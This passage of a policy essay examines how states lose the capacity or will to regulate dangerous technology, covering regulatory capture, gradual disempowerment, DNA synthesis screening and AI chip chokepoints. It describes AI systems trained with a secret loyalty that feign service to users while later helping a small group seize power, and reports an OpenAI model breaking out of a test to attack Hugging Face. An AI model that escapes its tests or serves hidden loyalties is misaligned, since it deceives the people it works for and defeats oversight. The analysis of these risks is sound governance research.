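They give four conditions that together produce this pattern. A fully defended point must be safe. With enough investment, the defender must be able to defend every point fully. At some lower level of investment, the attacker must be able to find gaps. And the attack must fail if it fails at every point, but achieve something if it succeeds at one. Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition, because interceptors miss and get in each other's way. If each interceptor has a 90 per cent chance of hitting and the defender fires one at each incoming missile, an attack with ten missiles lands one on average and an attack with a thousand lands a hundred, so the damage increases as both sides build larger arsenals.

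Garfinkel and Dafoe think defence may eventually win against drone swarms, but they are far from certain, and they consider an attack on a single target, such as a group of warships. The drones Russell describes could kill anybody in a city, so a defender would have to protect millions of people at once. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens and terrorism to future research, although these threats matter most for the argument about individuals and small groups. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

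The evidence on software is mixed. The first update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes a competition run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, in which an AI system found 77 per cent of the flaws the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code and repaired 61 per cent. If an attacker had the same system and it found the same flaws for both sides, the attacker would be left with the 16 of every 100 planted flaws that the defender had found but not repaired. If the two sides' finds were independent, the attacker would have about 30. This is why Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to gain when automated tools make the two sides' discoveries more alike. According to the update, it is unclear which side will benefit.

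These results all assume that defenders invest. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that an attacker who invests will have the advantage over a defender who doesn't, whatever the technology. Some large technology companies already invest in AI defences, but a government department that takes five years to replace its software could remain vulnerable long after defence has gained the advantage in principle.

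The economist Maxwell Tabarrok has argued that the balance between offence and defence rarely changes, partly because death rates from conflict show no long-run trend. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* replies that such deaths don't measure the balance. Nuclear weapons, for example, give the attacker an enormous advantage, but they have killed nobody in war since 1945 because governments are afraid to use them. Individuals bent on destruction probably wouldn't be deterred in the same way.

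Cheaper technology doesn't necessarily favour attackers. The first step of the spiral is plausible for engineered pathogens, uncertain for drones, and possibly only temporary for software.

### Dynamite and the growth of the police

Dynamite, which Alfred Nobel patented in 1867, was an earlier new weapon for individuals. It was far more powerful than gunpowder but stable enough to carry in a bag. Irish republicans bombed the London Underground, Scotland Yard and the House of Commons between 1883 and 1885, and anarchists bombed a Barcelona opera house and the French Chamber of Deputies in 1893. Newspapers and governments treated the bombings as a threat to civilisation. If the spiral were a general tendency, the attacks should have left states weaker.

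European states came out of the bombings of the late nineteenth century with more police. In 1883, bombings led London's Metropolitan Police to set up the Special Irish Branch, which later became the Special Branch and lasted until 2006. In April 1883, detectives discovered a nitroglycerine factory in Birmingham, and within days Parliament passed a law against making or possessing explosives in suspicious circumstances. France restricted anarchist propaganda in 1893 and 1894. After an anarchist murdered Empress Elisabeth of Austria in 1898, delegates from 21 countries met in Rome to discuss police cooperation.

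Russia suffered by far the worst of the violence. Revolutionaries killed Alexander II with a bomb in 1881, and they killed or wounded thousands of officials in the years around the revolution of 1905. The government responded with secret police and military courts. It survived until 1917, when it fell during the First World War. Terrorism may have made it more fragile, but that falls well short of showing that terrorism brought it down.

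The attacks of September 11 similarly led the United States to tighten security at borders and airports, pass the Patriot Act and pay for new surveillance technology. Later governments kept and extended these measures. Samuel Hammond, an economist at an American think tank, discusses the response in the first of three essays for the Foundation for American Innovation, *AI and Leviathan* (2023). He considers the measures an overreaction and cites an estimate that fear of flying led to 1,600 extra deaths on the roads in the year after the attacks.

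In these cases, citizens who felt unprotected gave the state more support rather than less. But the attacks were small or rare. Outside Russia, anarchists killed at most a few hundred people in more than thirty years, and the September 11 attacks took place on a single day. People may give a government more power after one failure, or after ten, and still abandon it if it fails every month for years. Nobody knows where that threshold lies, and these cases don't show it because no state in them came near it. They do suggest that a state will usually have some warning and a period of strong public support before any spiral of failure and lost support begins. Whether that helps with dangerous technology depends on whether the state spends those years on biologists and laboratory inspectors or on measures such as searching airline passengers' shoes.

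### Private protection and tax revenue

Violence has spread unevenly across the world, which suggests that not every state is losing the ability to protect its citizens. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) described a growing number of countries as largely secure, while 18 countries with 4 per cent of the world's population had nearly a quarter of all violent deaths. Some of the 18 were at war or, like Libya, had hardly any government, but the largest number were democracies. These figures are nearly ten years old and cover ordinary killing, so cheap weapons could still change the pattern.

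Paying for private protection doesn't by itself weaken a state either. Private security guards outnumber police officers in the United States, and the people who hire them still pay taxes, because employers deduct the money before they can withhold it. For the spiral to continue, citizens would have to evade taxes, vote for lower ones or leave the country because the state had failed to protect them. This could happen, but a frightened public could also vote for larger police budgets. There is no good evidence that failures of protection generally lead people to do these things, so the third step of the spiral is the most conjectural.

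*The Sovereign Individual* (1997), by James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg, reached the same conclusion by a different argument. It predicted that encryption and digital money would let the most productive people put their wealth beyond the reach of tax collectors. Governments would have to compete for them as businesses compete for customers, and the nation-state would fade away. It was right about some of the technology, since Bitcoin appeared twelve years later.

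Predictions that governments would lose tax revenue have been wrong so far. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, taxes averaged about a third of GDP in the late 1990s and about 34 per cent in 2023. Competition between governments did reduce the average corporate tax rate in these countries, from about 32 per cent in 2000 to about 24 per cent in the early 2020s, but total revenue held up. Governments also used the new technology themselves. Since 2017 tax authorities have automatically exchanged details of foreigners' bank accounts, and more than a hundred countries now take part.

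This record is evidence against the idea that new ways of hiding money soon leave governments poor, but it doesn't refute Davidson and Rees-Mogg, who expected the change to take decades. Regulators also need more than money.

### Falling behind without being attacked

Hammond's essays are mainly about how a state could keep its revenue and its police and still lose the ability to regulate. He begins with a thought experiment about cheap glasses that let people see through walls and clothing. Once they exist, people can stop caring about privacy, they can line their walls and clothes with lead, or the government can ban the glasses and inspect everyone's glasses. He doesn't think people would simply agree not to use them, because each person gains by having a pair even if everyone would prefer a world without them. He argues that societies will face many choices like this because of AI, and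 that if governments are slow, private organisations will make those choices instead.

The third essay of *AI and Leviathan* describes how that might happen in the United States, in a scenario that Hammond calls informed speculation. Agencies lose the ability to track a rapidly growing economy. Private arbitration replaces the courts, and neighbourhoods buy their own drones and surveillance. By the 2040s the federal government can barely control its own territory, and nobody can stop engineers in a private city who are about to switch on a superintelligent machine they know to be dangerous. Hammond concludes that the order of AI risks matters, because the earlier ones might destroy the institutions people will need to deal with the last.

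Hammond supports this argument with two historical comparisons. The larger is with the printing press, which he treats as a deep cause of the English Civil War. Printing was two centuries old by then, but output was only starting to rise sharply. Cheap print let religious dissenters find each other and organise against the Church, and Hammond writes that Parliament's controls over the press all but collapsed in 1643. But fighting had already begun in 1642, and historians usually date the collapse of censorship to 1641, when Parliament was in conflict with Charles I and abolished the Star Chamber, the court that enforced press licensing. So while print contributed to the political crisis, the crisis also helped to free the press.

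The war also made the English state stronger in some respects. Parliament introduced an excise, a tax on goods, in 1643 to pay for its army, and later governments kept it. Hammond believes that printing eventually helped to create the modern nation-state. The comparison therefore supports the idea that a state can lose control temporarily and then recover. In England, roughly two decades passed between the start of the war and the restoration of the monarchy in 1660. A loss of control that long would matter mainly if the worst technology arrived soon after the one that had weakened the state.

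Hammond's smaller comparison is with ride-hailing apps such as Uber. Cities used to control taxis through licences. The apps connected drivers directly with passengers and checked quality through ratings. According to Hammond, taxis' share of trips in markets like New York fell from about 90 per cent to about 10 per cent in five years. He calls this a small change of regime, because private platforms took over from a public commission in governing the trade.

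Later events in New York fit his account less well. In 2018 the city capped the number of ride-hailing vehicles, and its taxi commission then set minimum pay for drivers. The regulator had lagged behind the companies for several years, but it caught up because the cars have to drive on the city's streets and their owners can't move them to another jurisdiction overnight. Uber was also able to break the rules first and negotiate afterwards because badly regulated taxis kill very few people. If a regulator took seven years to catch up with the sale of dangerous DNA, it might be too late.

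The clearest mechanism Hammond describes is machine-made documents flooding public bodies. In his scenario, AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, and some agencies face what amounts to a denial-of-service attack, in which so many requests arrive that a system can't answer the genuine ones. A modest increase could be enough to create a growing backlog. Suppose an agency can examine 1,000 applications a week and receives 950. If software makes applications easier to write and 10 per cent more arrive, the agency receives 1,045 a week. After a year it has a backlog of 2,340, even though it can still examine as many applications as before.

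The agency could use similar software to read the applications, in which case the flood might do no harm. Hammond argues that American law and politics make this slow. He lists judicial review, procurement rules, the Senate filibuster and resistance from public-sector unions among the obstacles, and expects countries with more trusted governments and simpler systems to do better. He also predicts that tax revenue will fall in the 2030s as income shifts from wages to capital and AI accountants make everybody's finances more complicated. The revenue figures since 1997 give some reason to doubt this, though complicated tax avoidance needed expensive human experts in that period.

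### The narrow corridor

A government that responded to all this by seizing as much power as it could would create a different danger. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives only where state and society are about equally strong. If society is too strong, the state becomes an absent Leviathan, too weak to keep order or provide basic services, and if the state is too strong, it becomes a despotic Leviathan that society can't restrain. The corridor between these outcomes is narrow because state and society both keep trying to gain power, and a free country stays inside it only if each grows along with the other. Hammond's second essay contrasts Switzerland, which is highly decentralised but orderly, with Afghanistan, where mountains and clan loyalties have kept the state weak and the Taliban have offered order instead.

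Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, apply this framework to artificial general intelligence, by which they mean AI that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. They examine government at three levels:

- *Micro.* This is the level of individual decisions, such as whether to audit a taxpayer. AI could make these faster and cheaper, but it may be unclear who is responsible for a mistake.
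- *Meso.* Here the question is how an agency divides up its work. AI could replace a hierarchy of officials with one large system, and a few people might then control the whole agency.
- *Macro.* Voters and their representatives set the government's goals at this level. AI could speak for citizens who lack the time to take part, or give somebody a way to manipulate what the government hears.

Most of the dangers in the three-level analysis are of despotism or bad administration, arising from what a government does with AI once it has it. The danger of an absent Leviathan comes mainly from outside government, if AI spreads faster among individuals and private groups than within it. The analysis barely covers this difference in speed.

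Hammond's second essay gives two reasons to expect liberal governments to lose the race. Private companies adopt AI faster, and the law forbids governments from doing some things that companies can do. For example, if AI produced a nearly perfect lie detector, the American constitution would still protect suspects from having to incriminate themselves, while an employer could secretly analyse a recording of someone's face. A law bans employers from using lie detectors, but Hammond thinks nobody could enforce it against a hidden camera.

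The same essay also reports the best evidence on the other side, a case in which technology that spread through private business made the state more capable. The economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso studied the growth of the American federal bureaucracy between 1817 and 1905. Railways and telegraph lines reached different places at different times, which let them separate the effect of these technologies from the general growth of the country. They found that the government, which had relied on small networks of people who trusted each other, expanded as it became easier for politicians to monitor distant officials.

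Bullock and colleagues give a recent example of this. Human drivers often roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, and the police can't watch them all. Tesla's self-driving software learned the habit from them. In 2022 the American road safety regulator had Tesla change the software, which altered the behaviour of every car that used it. Bullock and colleagues use the case to warn about laws that become oppressive when nobody can break them. It also shows that automation sometimes reduces the number of parties a regulator has to control, here from millions of drivers to one company.

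They expect a contest over what they call legibility, meaning how much of society a government can see and measure. Electronic payments have made black markets easier to detect, while cryptocurrencies have given money launderers new options. But legibility is only part of state capacity. They cite a field study of a tax department that used machine learning to find fraudulent firms. The model identified such firms correctly, and inspectors visited and confirmed that they didn't exist. The department then acted late or inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for following up.

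## How a state is captured or stops wanting to regulate

A government can have money, inspectors and an obedient public and still fail to regulate a dangerous technology. This can happen in four ways: an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, the government comes to depend on the technology, it stops needing the citizens it should protect, or a small group seizes power. Some of these last much longer than others. A government that has only lost interest can recover in weeks because it still has its inspectors, but recovering from a dictatorship may take generations. In the three-rate model, recovery mattered most when the worst technology was far off.

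### Industry capture

George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) gives the standard account of capture. A state can coerce people, which even the largest company can't lawfully do, and an industry can profit by getting the state to use that power on its behalf. The industry may ask for subsidies, price controls, limits on substitutes for its products, or barriers against new competitors. Stigler thinks industries usually prefer barriers over cash subsidies, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it. He concludes that regulation, as a rule, "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

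Voters allow this because each of them loses so little. Stigler's example is the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers at least $5 billion a year, or $25 per person in a country of about 200 million. He supposes that the industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash, which would be $25 million each if a hundred firms shared it. That is enough for a firm to hire lobbyists, but few citizens will study oil policy to save $25. Citizens also can't vote on the quota by itself, because an election settles hundreds of questions at once. A politician who opposes ten industries gives all ten a reason to fund his opponent.

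The same reasoning applies to small risks of disaster. Suppose a weaker rule saves a few laboratories millions of dollars but adds a one in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills a tenth of the population. Each person's yearly risk of death rises by one in 100,000, roughly a twelfth of an American's risk of dying on the roads. Hardly anyone would campaign against so small an increase. But it amounts to an average of 3,300 deaths a year in a population of 330 million, even though nobody would die from such an accident in nearly every year.

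Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-distance freight to them. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, where roads were better, and where railways carried freight over longer distances and so were less threatened by trucks. These factors explained about half the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. A second test, on how early states licensed various occupations, gave results that he admits were not robust. One exception was that states with many livestock farmers were slower to license vets, probably because the farmers were an identifiable group of customers who could organise against it. The future victims of an engineered plague can't organise this way because nobody knows who they are.

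*Regulatory Capture* (2026) describes how the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling, failed badly as a safety regulator. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling platform exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers and releasing nearly five million barrels of oil. A federal investigation found that the agency had accepted meals, gifts and some illegal payments from oil companies and had rubber-stamped inspection reports. The state recovered only after the disaster, when the Obama administration abolished the agency and divided its work among three new ones.

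Stigler overstates his rule. A ProMarket retrospective fifty years later lists overclaiming first among the article's five main weaknesses. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports a milder version from the economist Sam Peltzman, in which a regulation can make people safer and still favour large companies. For example, drug firms must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, which a big firm can afford more easily than a small one.

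This milder capture might even help with dangerous technology, because a few large companies are easier to monitor than many small ones, as in Bostrom's proposal for DNA synthesis. But those companies will also be richer and better able to resist the next rule, and a rule they helped write may be strict about the dangers their rivals pose and lax about their own.

People who worry about regulatory capture in AI fear opposite outcomes. *AI safety and regulatory capture*, a 2025 paper in *AI & Society*, argues that powerful organisations could use safety rules to enrich themselves unjustly, and that AI safety has enormous potential for this. R Street, a free-market think tank, makes a similar point by comparing advocates of AI safety to the Baptists who supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales out of conviction, while bootleggers supported the bans for profit. The 17 experts interviewed for *How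 Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* were mainly concerned that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favour some goals over others. Fifteen said that companies gain influence by setting the agenda, and thirteen mentioned advocacy.

AIAL's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* found 249 instances of 27 patterns of capture in 100 articles about the EU AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. This is good evidence that companies tried to influence the rules and that people noticed. It is weaker evidence of how much they changed the rules, because the paper doesn't compare these rules with similar ones that companies didn't try to influence.

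A company's support for a rule doesn't prove capture either, since a good rule may also suit some companies. An industry that wants no rules can even use the charge of capture to its advantage, by warning that any rule would favour the biggest firms. But the biggest firms don't always want strict rules. *Reverse Regulatory Capture* notes that OpenAI lobbied to keep GPT out of the AI Act's high-risk category. Exemptions that match a lobbyist's requests and have no safety reason would be better evidence of capture, as would inspectors who stop finding faults while accidents continue. The best evidence would be a comparison like Stigler's, showing that governments facing the same danger wrote weaker rules where the industry was stronger.

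### Depending on the technology

The Minerals Management Service also had a conflict of interest. It collected billions of dollars a year in royalties from the oil companies it inspected, so an inspector who stopped a well also stopped a payment to the government. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict until 1975, because it had to both promote the nuclear industry and keep it safe. A regulator in this position may go easy on an industry even if nobody lobbies it, because strict enforcement would hurt the state.

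A state can also depend on a technology for its defence. If officials think a rival country will develop a weapon anyway, they may decide that restraining their own laboratories is riskier than letting them continue, even though they understand the danger. Dependence on expertise is harder to notice. If only a product's makers understand it, an agency will have to ask them how to test it, and will have trouble telling whether their answer is honest or merely serves their interests.

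In *Locked Down*, an essay on American AI policy, Anton Leicht argues that the United States government and its leading AI companies increasingly depend on each other. In his view, the government needs the companies for its strategic lead and for a stock market that has risen with them, and the companies will accept a great deal of government control to keep competing.

Because the dependence is mutual, it may lead a government to seek control of the technology without wanting less of it, as the American government did with the atomic bomb. Officials might keep a dangerous AI system out of private hands and still hurry its development for the army. That would reduce the danger from individuals but do little about the danger from states.

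Signs of harmful dependence would include exemptions for military suppliers, fines that officials suspend when share prices fall, and safety agencies that publish companies' test results without being able to repeat the tests. The clearest sign would be a government that judged a product too dangerous to use but kept using it because its departments couldn't work without it.

### States that no longer need their citizens

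Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower change that requires neither lobbying nor a plot. They argue that states serve their citizens partly because citizens vote, but also because states need people to work, pay taxes, staff offices and fight. They suspect that this need matters more than voting, and that people overlook it because no state has ever been without it. AI could remove it as follows:

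1. AI systems do more of the work, so more of the state's revenue comes from the profits they generate.
2. The state gains less from having educated and prosperous citizens and loses less by neglecting them.
3. Machines replace soldiers and police officers who could have refused orders, and better surveillance lets the state stop protests before they grow.
4. AI systems draft and interpret so much of the law that citizens, and even politicians, can't follow it. Elections continue but decide less.

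Nobody has to intend the result. Each government automates because machines are cheaper, or because it fears falling behind governments that have already automated.

Drago and Laine's *Intelligence Curse* (2025) argues that if AI can replace workers, powerful actors will lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people. It names this problem after the "resource curse", the tendency of some states rich in oil or minerals to neglect their people.

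*Position* (2026), a paper proposing a "token tax" on AI, makes the same comparison and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where governments have used oil money to give citizens free schooling and health care but little say in how the country is run. The comparison is better without the claim about poverty. A state that doesn't need taxes from its citizens may still treat them well, but the citizens have less power to insist on it. Norway is an encouraging exception, perhaps because it was already a democracy when it found oil.

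The paper urges governments to pass the tax while they still have reasons to. But a state funded by such a tax would depend more on AI and less on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues raise this problem with redistribution in general. If the state hands out the wealth that AI creates, citizens come to depend on the state just as it stops depending on them.

Pensioners are a partial counterexample. They do little paid work and no military service, but democracies spend heavily on them because they vote and because younger voters expect to draw a pension one day. So votes can protect people whom the economy doesn't need, at least while most other people are still working.

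*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. This is a weakness if AI depends on the institutions that decay. Data centres need reliable electricity and investors who trust the courts to enforce contracts, so serious political decay might slow AI progress before states could do without people.

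It is also unclear how much this change would harm regulation. Rulers who cared nothing for the public would still want to prevent a plague that could kill them. They would have less reason to spend money preventing dangers they could shelter from, and very little reason to restrain the AI systems that produced their revenue.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring, among other things, the shares of national income that go to labour and to AI, the complexity of legislation, and the role of AI in courts and security forces. They note that labour's share of American GDP has stayed around 60 per cent for over a century. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes still bring in more than four fifths of federal revenue. By these measures the process has barely begun. It would also need very capable AI to get far, so it can't explain a failure to regulate earlier systems, though it might leave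 a state unwilling to regulate later ones.

### Seizure by a small group

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a few people could use AI to take over a state. Seizing power has always required many helpers, who can refuse or expose the plot. Suppose a coup needs 1,000 soldiers and officials, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that it stays secret is about one in 23,000. If machines do most of the work and the plot needs only twenty people, that chance rises to 82 per cent.

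Soldiers don't decide independently of one another. About half of the coups attempted since 1950 succeeded, partly because officers tend to join the side they expect to win. Soldiers are therefore a weaker check on a coup than they would be if each decided independently, and replacing them with machines would remove less protection, though still some.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three sources of danger. A head of state could order that military AI systems obey him personally. Someone inside an AI company could train systems with a secret loyalty, so that they appear to serve their users but would later help him take power. A small group could have exclusive access to systems much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

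A secret loyalty is designed to be hard to detect, so outsiders would have to look for conditions that let someone create one, such as company leaders being able to use the strongest models without leaving records, or one person being able to change the training process alone. In government, warning signs would include a military system that takes orders from a single office with no human who could refuse them, and a leader who denies the courts and legislature the AI systems his own staff uses.

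A group that took power this way might be very good at regulating everyone else's technology. The state would keep its capacity to regulate, but nobody could use it against the rulers, and the main danger would then come from the state itself.

### The AI record in 2025 and 2026

In the United States, 2025 at first looked like a year of retreat from AI regulation. On his first day in office, President Trump revoked a 2023 order that required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. In August, backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political fund of more than $100 million, to oppose candidates who wanted strict AI laws. In December, Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

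The spending fits Stigler's theory, but it shows only that companies wanted influence, and they didn't all want the same thing. Early in 2026, for example, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group supporting candidates who favoured safeguards. Much of the industry supported a moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 against it in July 2025. A Pew survey cited by R Street may help explain the vote. It found that 57 per cent of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high, while only 25 per cent rated its benefits as high. When enough voters care about an issue, it matters in elections even if each of them bears only a small share of the harm.

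California then passed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic, one of the companies it covers, had endorsed it. A year earlier the governor had vetoed a stricter bill that many AI companies opposed. Even if SB 53 only requires what the companies already did, it stops them from quietly giving up those practices when competition gets harder. Its maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for a company with revenue of $20 billion a year, which takes in that much in under half an hour.

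The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker still, because it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The Associated Press reported that Trump and the heads of six technology companies had agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for each company. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that companies' own safety measures, including tests and alignment techniques, also serve to influence the law. The accord could do the same if companies use it to tell Congress that a statute is unnecessary. One test will be whether these companies oppose a law that would make the same promises binding.

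### Powers on paper and powers used

During 2026 the American government also began to control AI companies more directly, mostly without new laws. Leicht reports that officials stopped Anthropic from widening access to Project Glasswing, its programme for sharing a powerful model with selected partners, and told OpenAI to delay its 5.6 series of models. They also imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 that took the model off the market. They accepted its release only after long negotiations over the filters that make it refuse dangerous requests.

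Leicht believes security concerns will keep pulling Washington towards more control, whatever its officials think about free markets. One of OpenAI's models has already broken out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and he expects weaker developers and hostile users to have similar capabilities before long. He also argues that the government can keep its control, because it can monitor the chips and data centres AI depends on and use the best AI to monitor everybody else's.

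Leicht's account of how one order came about contradicts a simple story of capture. Executive Order 14409, on AI and cybersecurity, gives the National Security Agency a central role in deciding which models are a security matter, and sets up voluntary government access to models before release. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, fought the original version but won only a short delay and a shorter review. According to Leicht, small banks worried about cyberattacks had taken their concerns to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Like Stigler's livestock farmers, the banks were an organised group with a lot to lose, and they could push back against a powerful industry.

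But this kind of control is fragile. Leicht says the government often partly reverses its interventions, and developers comply partly because they fear something worse and have never tested its threats. A company that refused and won in court could show that much of the power had no legal basis. The government also declined to publish its planned framework for access to the most capable models, so companies and the public can't tell what the rules are.

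Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI models, test the models, order them off the market, and fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. These powers are much clearer than any the American government has, but by early October the Commission had held them for only two months, which is too short to judge whether it will use them against a company that resists.

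According to the National Law Review, an EU law in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Companies had lobbied for simpler rules, so it is reasonable to suspect capture. But regulators also needed technical standards that weren't ready, and a delay for that reason would be a failure of capacity rather than will. A further delay after the standards are ready would be much harder to attribute to a lack of capacity.

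Other measures mainly help governments see what companies are doing. Illinois has passed an AI audit law, and Reuters reported on 30 September 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection and competition agency, was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Both could tell officials more, but the findings will help only if somebody acts on them. The tax department that used machine learning to find fake firms, for example, had no procedure for closing them.

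The United States went from revoking a reporting rule to taking a commercial model off the market in less than two years. The will to regulate can therefore return much faster than a state can rebuild a lost body of experts, which counts against the fear that reluctance will last until the worst technology arrives. But it returned after alarming events that did fairly limited damage, and other technologies may not give warnings that do so little harm.

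More control can also make a seizure of power easier. If the National Security Agency sees the strongest models first and classifies what it learns, a few officials will have something close to the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about. Leicht would spread the power by keeping civilian agencies involved, passing a law through Congress soon, and relying on outside evaluators. He supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would give such evaluators a formal role. After the Hugging Face attack, two private organisations, Redwood Research and METR, examined what had gone wrong, and he thinks many people would have trusted an intelligence agency less. But unless the law guarantees evaluators access to companies' models, a company can shut out those who find too many problems.

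## How a technology moves out of a regulator's reach

Even a capable and willing government can lose control of a technology because the technology changes. Something that once required a large factory may later be made by a machine on a laboratory bench, where factory inspectors won't see it.

### What makes a good chokepoint

No government can watch everyone who might misuse a technology, so regulators look for a chokepoint, a scarce input that every user needs. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) gives four reasons why specialised AI chips are a chokepoint. Large collections of chips are detectable, advanced training needs many chips, chips are easy to count, and few companies can make them. The same tests can be applied to other technologies.

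Fissile material, meaning plutonium and highly enriched uranium, is a good chokepoint by these criteria. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about six kilograms of plutonium. Weapon designers have since managed with somewhat less, but physics sets a minimum, and after eighty years a bomb still needs more than a few grams. A few kilograms are easy to hide, but the reactors and enrichment plants that produce them are much harder to hide. The chokepoint would weaken if production became cheap, which is why Bostrom objects to laser enrichment.

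Synthetic DNA and AI chips are weaker chokepoints, for different reasons.

| | Fissile material | Synthetic DNA | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes it | Mostly states, in large plants | Many companies, and machines in laboratories | A few very advanced factories |
| Amount a dangerous use needs | Kilograms, nearly constant | Very little | Thousands of chips to train a leading model, but fewer each year for a given ability |
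| What weakens control | Cheaper enrichment | Benchtop machines, and suppliers that don't screen | Better algorithms, and the spread of chips |

### DNA synthesis and the rules of 2026

Laboratories used to order DNA from specialist companies, but benchtop synthesisers now let them make it themselves. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* describes existing national and international rules as inadequate for these machines.

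The main safeguard is screening, in which a supplier compares each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins. If there is a match, the supplier looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, explains why voluntary screening is hard to sustain. It costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning a customer away, so a company that skips it may win the order. Gammack is an executive at a DNA synthesis company, so he has an interest in rules that bind his competitors, but the incentive he describes is real. He also expects comparison with known sequences to become less reliable as AI helps people design DNA unlike anything in nature.

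The American government has recognised this danger since at least 2010, when it issued voluntary guidance. It revised the guidance in 2023, and an executive order then made screening a condition of federal research funding, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). President Trump revoked that order, the 2023 order on AI, when he took office. In May 2025 he gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the screening framework. More than 400 days later, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) wrote to ask whether a new framework existed. The White House issued one on 5 November 2026, fifteen months after the deadline.

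NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, sets out the current rules:

- Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers.
- To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also check customers, report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years.
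- A benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use.
- Violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

The rules take full effect in October 2027. They are stricter than the framework they replace, which relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves, but they don't cover laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money. A later president can also revise them without Congress.

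*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report that draws on *Science*, says that Drew Endy of Stanford considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will get the money to do so much work so quickly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the policy applies only to new machines. It encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones but doesn't require them to. The government took only eighteen months to replace the framework it had thrown into doubt, but machines that laboratories bought in the meantime may stay outside the new controls for as long as they work.

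Other measures could close some of the gaps. A U.S. Senate bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, would have the Commerce Secretary issue binding rules for suppliers, whoever their customers are. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in favour of compulsory screening. The European Commission has included screening in its own biotechnology legislation, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026). Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to sell in the American market.

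Screening orders for synthetic DNA would leave considerable risk even if it met its targets. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) calls synthetic DNA an outstanding chokepoint. Its goals for 2030 are that more than 80 per cent of suppliers screen orders and that 90 per cent of suppliers recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80 per cent screened and 90 per cent of those caught a dangerous order, 28 per cent of suppliers would still fill it. A state might need 99 per cent reliability if attempts were frequent. Screening is more useful as one of several obstacles and as a way to alert the police to an attempt early.

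### Chips, and how fast the need for them falls

AI chips are harder to make than DNA. A few factories produce almost all the advanced ones, using memory and lithography machines that also come from a handful of suppliers, and most of the world's AI computing power is in fairly few large data centres. But the amount of computation needed for a given ability keeps falling as researchers improve their methods. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that it falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year.

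If the computing needed to train a dangerous model falls k-fold each year, it falls by a factor of kᵗ after t years. A thousand-fold fall therefore takes log 1,000 ÷ log k years, which is 6.3 years when k is 3 and 1.7 years when k is 60. If such a model takes 100,000 chips to train today, training it in the same time with sixteen chips would require a 6,250-fold fall.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Time to fall 1,000-fold | Time from 100,000 chips to 16 |
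|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6.3 years | 8.0 years |
| 10-fold | 3.0 years | 3.8 years |
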